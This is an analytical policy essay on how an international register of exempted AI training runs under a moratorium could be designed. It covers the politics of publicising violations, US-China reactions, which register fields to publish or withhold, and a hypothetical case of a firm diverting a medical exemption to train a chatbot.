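When a search of the register exposes a secret run, the authority has to decide whether to announce it. Publicity can shame a state into stopping, but Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, describe two ways it can encourage others to break the same rules. Other states may feel threatened and arm themselves. They may also conclude that violations are more common than they had thought, and that breaking the rules would therefore hurt their own reputations less.

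Carnegie and Carson's model has a violator, a well-informed enforcer and a third state that might follow the violator's example. The enforcer does best to publicise the violation if this would make the violator stop, or if the third state would comply regardless. It does best to hide the violation if the violator will not stop and the third state would copy it. They say declassified documents on nuclear weapons fit this pattern. American leaders concealed what they knew about other countries' programmes when they thought those programmes were irreversible and likely to be copied.

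Many secret training runs would meet the same description, because the developer could finish and copy the model before anyone noticed. An enforcer who followed this logic would often stay silent.

That would undermine the reassurance the register was meant to provide. In the example above, India's search relied on people reporting what they found. If an authority did the searching and hid half of the violations it discovered, the chance of public exposure would fall from 60 to 30 percent, and India's estimate after hearing nothing would be 23 percent instead of 15. Carnegie and Carson accept that concealment can weaken confidence in the rules, and suggest that an international organisation with less discretion may sometimes be a better monitor. This is a good reason for an AI treaty to make publication automatic, even though some announcements would do harm.

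Lawful exemptions could have a similar effect. If a register listed 60 exemptions in the moratorium's first year, a member that had never asked for one might decide that the rules were mostly for show. Most of the 60 could be for small medical models, but readers would know that only if the entries gave each model's size and purpose.

### What Washington and Beijing are saying

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that restraint by both sides is the rational choice for each. Few officials in Washington or Beijing talk as though they believe this. An article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), quotes President Trump as wanting to keep the United States ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that a moratorium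 would make the country lose its competitive edge.

Chinese officials reacted badly to Dario Amodei's September essay on pacing AI, which also asked Washington not to sell advanced chips to China. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry described his warning as fearmongering. Chinese experts argued that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Global Times).

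Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, added to the objections in December. He told a forum in Hong Kong, "Development is paramount," and said regulation should make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back (Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

Beijing still sees dangers in AI. In September the minister of state security listed six main risks, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The experts Chen interviewed also called for cooperation because, they said, the winner of a race could not escape the dangers. China seems to object mainly to slowing down on American terms. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) predicts that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second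 place, and argues that the United States should be ready to use trade pressure to get a mutual one.

A register could ease this suspicion or strengthen it. If nine of the first ten exemptions went to American companies, Chinese readers would take it as proof that the moratorium existed to preserve an American lead. A more even list, with the same limits for everyone, would be some evidence against that view. Requests for technical details could also add to the suspicion. According to *MAD problem*, some people in China fear that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain the country's secrets.

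American chip policy will also affect the answer. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between a more transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of chip controls, and predicts a policy somewhere between the two. Under strict controls, China would have more reason to hide where its remaining chips were and what it was training on them.

Companies have been more willing to disclose than governments. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's loss figures by disclosing its own while delaying its next large run, so disclosure does not necessarily make a close competitor speed up. But the two companies share a government and a legal system, and a few weeks is too short to tell whether either has secretly sped up.

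### Matching requests

Publication could also speed up a race by prompting countries to request the exemptions their rivals have received. Suppose the American defence laboratory gets permission for its model of how viruses evade vaccines. China may ask for the same permission, even if it had not planned such a model, because it does not want to be left without one. Russia and India could follow.

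How far this spreads depends on how many requests each grant prompts and what share of them the authority approves. If each grant prompts three requests and the authority approves a fifth of them, one grant leads to 0.6 more on average, those lead to 0.36 more, and so on. The total, including the original grant, is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5. If the authority approves 40 percent, each grant leads to 1.2 more, and the total keeps growing until states run out of chips or plausible purposes. A slightly more lenient authority could therefore turn a few exceptions into a general loophole.

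Secrecy would prevent only some of this. The United States and China would see each other's exemptions under the MIRI draft anyway, and other countries might apply for an exemption without first seeing another country receive one. Argentina and Türkiye registered exemptions for chemicals without knowing whether they used the chemicals, and a government that could not see what its rivals had obtained would have more reason to apply as a precaution.

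Some matching would be harmless. Two small models for designing antibodies are not much more dangerous than one, and the second might be useful. Matching is more harmful when the model offers a military advantage, or when the authority approves the second request only because it approved the first. The United States and China, with their mutual veto, could easily fall into this habit. A public list with dates would at least make the pattern visible. If a Chinese approval followed every American one by a month or two, for a similar purpose, other members could ask whether anyone had judged the second request on its merits.

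The authority could weaken the incentive by taking applications in rounds, perhaps every three months, and announcing all its decisions together before any of the runs began. States would apply without knowing what their rivals were about to receive, although they could still respond in the next round. A yearly limit on the total compute for exempted runs would stop grants from multiplying, but states might then rush to claim their share.

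Sharing the results would address the motive more directly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging their projects. If the French company had to offer its antibody predictions to every member state on fair terms, other governments would have less need to train their own model. The company would want payment for this, and it may prefer to forgo the exemption. Sharing the virus model would spread the danger, so the members could instead run one such project jointly or refuse everyone an exemption.

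## The least that could be published

A shorter public entry gives rivals less to react to but leaves outsiders with less to check. No treaty or law appears to specify what an entry for an exempted training run should contain, but a minimum list can borrow a good deal from several researchers' proposals for reporting or registering large runs.

### Existing proposals

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to be open about this unless doing so would increase the risk or reveal more commercial information than the benefit justified. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests eight things they could disclose before a run: its dates, its compute in FLOP, the training data, the model's expected abilities, how the company will monitor the run, the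 site and its owner, the security measures, and who will test the model.

Belfield mostly leaves open whether each item should go to the public or only to governments. The most useful idea for a register is that readers can check the items against each other. A long run on many chips should use a lot of FLOP and data and produce a capable model, so inconsistent figures would prompt questions. In separate work, Belfield suggests that advance notice could eventually become prior approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches.

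Other proposals would share nearly all the information only with officials. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists registering large runs with a government before they start, including details of their architecture, compute, data and training techniques. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) published an early proposal for a national registry of large models, to which developers would disclose information confidentially.

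*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes such a registry in detail. The registry would be confidential, except that anyone could check whether a particular model was registered. This may be the smallest public register anyone has proposed for AI. Registration would come too late for a moratorium, because developers wouldn't register a model until they were about to release it. McKernon and colleagues chose that stage because earlier figures are less reliable and developers never release many of the models they try out. They accept that governments should eventually learn about models during development.

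The EU already varies the precision of some figures according to the reader. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies a voluntary code, the AI Office can ask for training compute to two significant figures and training time in days. National authorities can get only the order of magnitude of the compute and one of four ranges for the time, the shortest being under a month. The public has no right to either version, and the Commission's *Transparency Chapter* only encourages companies to consider publishing what they have documented.

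*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for models that companies use internally. The public would get high-level summaries, and regulators and auditors would get the details.

### Twelve public fields

The fields in this table are a proposal, not an existing standard. They draw on the work above and on the registers for chemicals and clinical trials. The authority would publish each entry before the run started and update it afterwards.

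| Field | Abuse it helps expose | Who could check it, and how | What a competitor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry number, in an unbroken sequence | Undeclared run, favouritism | Anyone with an older copy; applicants, who know their own number | How many requests there are |
| Responsible state | Favouritism | Other states, from company records | Almost nothing |
| Operator and its parent company | All four | Employees, journalists and customers | That this company plans a large run |
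| Legal ground | Favouritism | Lawyers, by comparing decisions | Very little |
| Purpose category | Diverted run | Employees during the run; customers from the finished product | The company's field of work |
| Compute, to an order of magnitude | Grossly oversized run, favouritism | Member states, from audited chip use | The rough cost |
| Start and end quarter | Undeclared or oversized run | Employees; satellite analysts, if the site is large | A rough launch date |
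| Expiry date | Oversized run | Employees; inspectors, from usage logs | The latest the run can end |
| Deciding body and vote | Favouritism | Governments, which know how they voted | Nothing |
| Inspection status | Oversized or diverted run | Member states, from the inspectors' conclusions | Little, unless there is a breach |
| Amendments | Oversized or diverted run, favouritism | Anyone with an older copy | Whether the run has grown or slipped |
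| Commitment to the full file | Any, if somebody alters the file | Inspectors now; everyone after publication | Nothing |

The authority should number every request, including those that are refused or withdrawn. Each number would stay in the sequence with the outcome beside it, and applicants could check that their own requests were listed.

Rounding compute to the nearest order of magnitude can hide whether a run was above or below 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban starts, because every run between about 3.2 × 10²³ and 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be listed as "10²⁴". A range between round numbers, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, avoids this problem without revealing more. Even so, the range would expose an excess only if it were very large.

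The purpose category is the only field that helps much against diversion, so it needs to be specific enough for somebody to prove it wrong. It could, for example, include the model's inputs and outputs. The Commission's form has tick-boxes for these (text, images, audio or video), and an exemption could be more precise. Unlike "medical technology", the entry "Medical: takes protein sequences, produces binding scores" would rule out a chatbot, and it still would not reveal which disease the company was working on.

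For a request made under the MIRI draft, the entry's record of the vote should include whether the United States and China each reviewed the request. Recording only the absence of a veto would not show this.

Inspection status could have four values: not yet inspected, within terms, breach found and access refused. The first would be useful because other members could see if most of one country's runs had ended without an inspection, and ask why.

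Published amendments should include withdrawals. Under the Stockholm Convention, a state can withdraw its exemption at any time by writing to the secretariat, and the chemical registers show the notice. An AI register should likewise keep the old entry and mark it as withdrawn. Other changes need to appear only if they alter a public field. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body approve a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, and publishing those would reveal methods without exposing any abuse.

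### Five fields to leave out

| Field | Abuse it would help expose | Who could check it, and how | What a competitor would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compute | Oversized run | Inspectors, from meters; outsiders only if they knew the chips and dates | The cost, and a better guess at the model's size |
| Architecture | Hardly any | Inspectors, from the code | Which ideas the company thinks deserve a large run |
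| Data | Diverted run | Inspectors, on site | Suppliers and new kinds of data |
| Site | Undeclared or oversized run | Satellite analysts and local people | Who uses the data centre |
| Expected capabilities | Diverted run | Inspectors; testers after the run | The company's capability roadmap |

Whether to publish a run's site is the hardest decision. Belfield points out that a cluster drawing a gigawatt makes economic sense only for training a frontier model, so the location of the largest runs will become obvious anyway. That is a good argument for publishing the sites of those runs, but not of small ones. The French company's 2,000 chips would draw only about 3 megawatts, so a thief would have trouble finding them without an address.

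At least in Europe, some information about the data would still be available if the register left it out. When a general-purpose model is released, the register could link to the training-data summary that EU law requires. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* allows the summary to describe some sources in narrative form. A narrow medical model, however, would probably not need a summary.

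Publishing expected capabilities creates security risks as well as commercial ones. McKernon and colleagues warn that test results and risk assessments could show malicious people how to get dangerous abilities out of a model. Member states could read a summary instead.

The entry should still list all five fields and give a reason for withholding each. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), a survey of 34 European registers of government algorithms, recommends that public bodies explain missing information instead of leaving a field empty. A blank might mean that the authority withheld the information or that nobody asked for it.

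### One entry, three versions

Here is how the French antibody run might appear in mid-August 2030, using an imaginary company called Miravel. The example divides the information roughly as the arms control treaties do, so the United States and China see no more than other members unless their nationals are among the inspectors.

| | Public | Other member states | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 31 | 31 | 31 |
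| Responsible state | France | France | France |
| Operator | Miravel; no parent company | Same, plus the data-centre operator | Same, plus everyone with access to the model |
| Legal ground | Article IV(4), medical technology | Same, with a summary of the reasons | Same, with the full reasons |
| Purpose | Medical: takes protein sequences, produces binding scores | Predicts how antibodies bind to influenza viruses | The training code |
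| Compute | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Limit of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 2,000 H100s | Daily use of each chip |
| Dates | Third quarter of 2030 | 8 July to 20 August | Start and end of every job |
| Expiry | 30 September 2030 | Same | Same |
| Decision | Director-general, 14 May; United States and China reviewed it; no veto | Same, with any objections | Same, with working papers |
| Inspection | Within terms, 2 August | Inspectors' written conclusion | Full report |
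| Amendments | None | None | Two small changes to the training procedure |
| Architecture | Withheld: commercial | Withheld: commercial | Full design |
| Data | Withheld: commercial | Broad types of data | All data, on site |
| Site | Withheld: security | Withheld: security | Address and floor plan |
| Expected capabilities | Withheld: security | Summary of any dangerous abilities | Full forecast |
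| Commitment | 64-character code | Same code | The file behind the code |

### A chatbot under a medical exemption

Suppose Miravel actually plans to use its exemption for an antibody model to train a general-purpose chatbot, with a little protein data mixed in. Its 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about what was used to train DeepSeek-V3, and better methods should make the chatbot more capable than that model.

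Inspectors have the first chance to notice, because they review the data before the run begins. If Miravel submits its real data, they will find trillions of words of ordinary text and refuse to approve the run. Miravel would therefore have to show them genuine antibody data and switch to other data after they signed. The draft's list of approved methods would not help inspectors, because many of the same techniques work for both proteins and language.

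During the run, the inspectors can ask for a checkpoint and type a few questions into it. An antibody model can't hold a conversation, so coherent answers would expose the switch. Miravel could have prepared a false checkpoint, however, so rerunning random parts of the training would be a stronger test.

Other states would probably notice nothing at this stage. They know that Miravel has 2,000 chips and a limit of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but both figures would be the same whether it was training a chatbot or an antibody model. They would have to rely on the inspectors or on their own spies.

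Satellite images would not help the public either, since the chips draw the same power whatever they are training. Miravel's own employees, however, could notice a false entry. An engineer who had spent the summer cleaning up web pages could see "produces binding scores" in the public entry and know that something was wrong. If the entry listed only "medical technology", the engineer might assume that the text was for a medical assistant.

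If Miravel released the chatbot in November, everyone could compare it with the entry, though the training run would be over by then. Miravel might claim that it had built the chatbot from somebody else's open model, using less than the 10²² FLOP that requires a report. Business customers in Europe could check this claim against the Commission's form, where developers are asked to name any existing model they started from. That answer is intended for businesses that build on the model as well as for officials. Miravel could lie on the form too, but it would then be misleading its customers.

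Whichever fields the register made public, none of the three audiences would notice if Miravel fooled the inspectors, kept the chatbot for its own use and had no employee willing to speak up. The same would be true if the inspectors knew but their governments had agreed to say nothing.

The entry also does little to reveal an oversized run. If Miravel kept all its chips training until the exemption expired on 30 September, it would have 85 days instead of 44 and could reach 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice its limit. That total would still be within the published range, and the run would still fall within the published quarter. Other states know the exact limit and the planned end date, so they could object if they learned that training had continued into September. An expiry date closer to the planned end would leave less time for extra training.

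### Objections from security officials

A security official might accept most of these fields but object to naming the operator and the size of the run. McKernon and colleagues list model size and training compute among the details that could be hazardous to publish, partly because publishing them could encourage a race. A register would also directly disclose that the run exists. Charnock and colleagues warn that even information about how a company divides its compute, or which family a model belongs to, could reveal a new pretraining run to competitors well before release.

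The objection is stronger for a small company than for OpenAI or Google. Nobody would be surprised to learn that Google was training a model. But few thieves had heard of Miravel, and they can learn from the entry that it will have something worth stealing by the end of September.

Hiding the operator's name would protect Miravel, but outsiders could no longer connect the chatbot with the exemption, and the public would lose its best chance of noticing the diversion. Giving only the year of the run instead of the quarter would weaken public scrutiny less. If officials still wanted to remove a field, the compute range would be the best choice. It can reveal only runs that go far over the limit, and member states see the exact limit anyway. Beyond that, it mainly shows readers whether most exempted models are small.

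Competition law is less of an obstacle than companies may suggest. Belfield accepts that regulators sometimes treat release dates and cost structures as sensitive, but argues that the concern is about selected competitors sharing this information privately. Publishing it, or giving it to a government, should not raise the same problem.

Some military runs would still need an entry that is blank except for its number. The authority should decide this separately for each run, or governments will soon claim a security reason for every laboratory.

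### Objections from civil society

Campaigners might reply that even the longer purpose category is too vague to contest. "Binding scores" could describe a model for designing vaccines or one for designing toxins, and a reader who suspected toxins would have no way to show it.

They could also point to the record of algorithm registers, in which public authorities list the software they use to make or support decisions. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in 2020. Peljto and colleagues cite research by Cath and Jansen, who found that both covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out sensitive ones such as detecting welfare fraud and predicting crime. An AI authority could similarly publish careful entries for antibody models and label everything contentious "safety research".

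The best answer is probably to take the choice of categories away from the authority. Peljto and colleagues report a recommendation that public bodies define such categories together with civil society. A treaty could set the first list, require public consultation on any change, and forbid a category called "other". It could also require the authority to split any category that came to cover more than, say, a fifth of all exemptions.

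Readers also need a way to submit objections. Lorenz's proposal for a German register would let any user submit feedback. A reply after two months would come too late to affect a 44-day run, so the authority might have to answer serious objections within a week and add the number of unresolved ones to the entry. That would invite frivolous complaints from competitors, but the authority could reject those quickly.

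This information would not let campaigners prove that a model was dangerous. They would depend on member states for that, since member states can read the exact purpose of a training run and ask for an inspection.

### Who would read the register?

Publishing an entry achieves little if nobody has the time or knowledge to use it. Peljto and colleagues describe research by Nieuwenhuizen in which Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups found the information in government algorithm registers of limited use. Only 5 percent of entries included an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, and more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that such registers should be written mainly for specialist intermediaries, not ordinary citizens.

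The same research found that filling in an entry made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. This is a benefit even if nobody reads the entry. Likewise, an official who has to write down what an exempted model produces will at least have to ask the developer.

Reading an AI register would take fairly little work. Suppose it gained 60 entries a year, and a researcher spent two days on each entry and another four weeks on each of the six most suspicious. That comes to about 240 working days, or one full-time job. Structured data with dated versions, which Lorenz also proposes, would reduce the work.

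Finding independent evidence costs much more, and few organisations do it. The database described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* has growing but still limited coverage. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimated that the group's dataset covered 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The group's December estimate was 46 percent, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. In November, Epoch AI also published a study of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in northern China, so outside researchers can examine at least some Chinese sites. The Federation of American Scientists notes that other public listings of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy.

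The public therefore depends heavily on a handful of groups, mostly in rich countries. If one of them lost its funding or relied on AI companies for money, the register would have far fewer capable readers. Many member governments would be no better equipped. A small country could read Miravel's full application and still have nobody who could tell whether 2,000 chips was a reasonable number.

A fee on applications could pay for more readers. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, Miravel's run would cost about $4.2 million, so a 1 percent fee would raise $42,000. Sixty similar runs a year would raise about $2.5 million, enough for perhaps fifteen researchers. The authority should not choose who gets the money, since the researchers would be looking for its mistakes. An independent foundation could award multi-year grants and reserve some for groups outside the United States and China.

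Customers are another possible audience, and many of them already have lawyers and technical staff. McKernon and colleagues propose fining businesses that use an unregistered model when the law requires registration. If a treaty did the same for exempted models, a hospital buying Miravel's product would have to look up entry 31 and check that the description matched the product. The register would gain many more readers at little public cost, but only for models that somebody sells.
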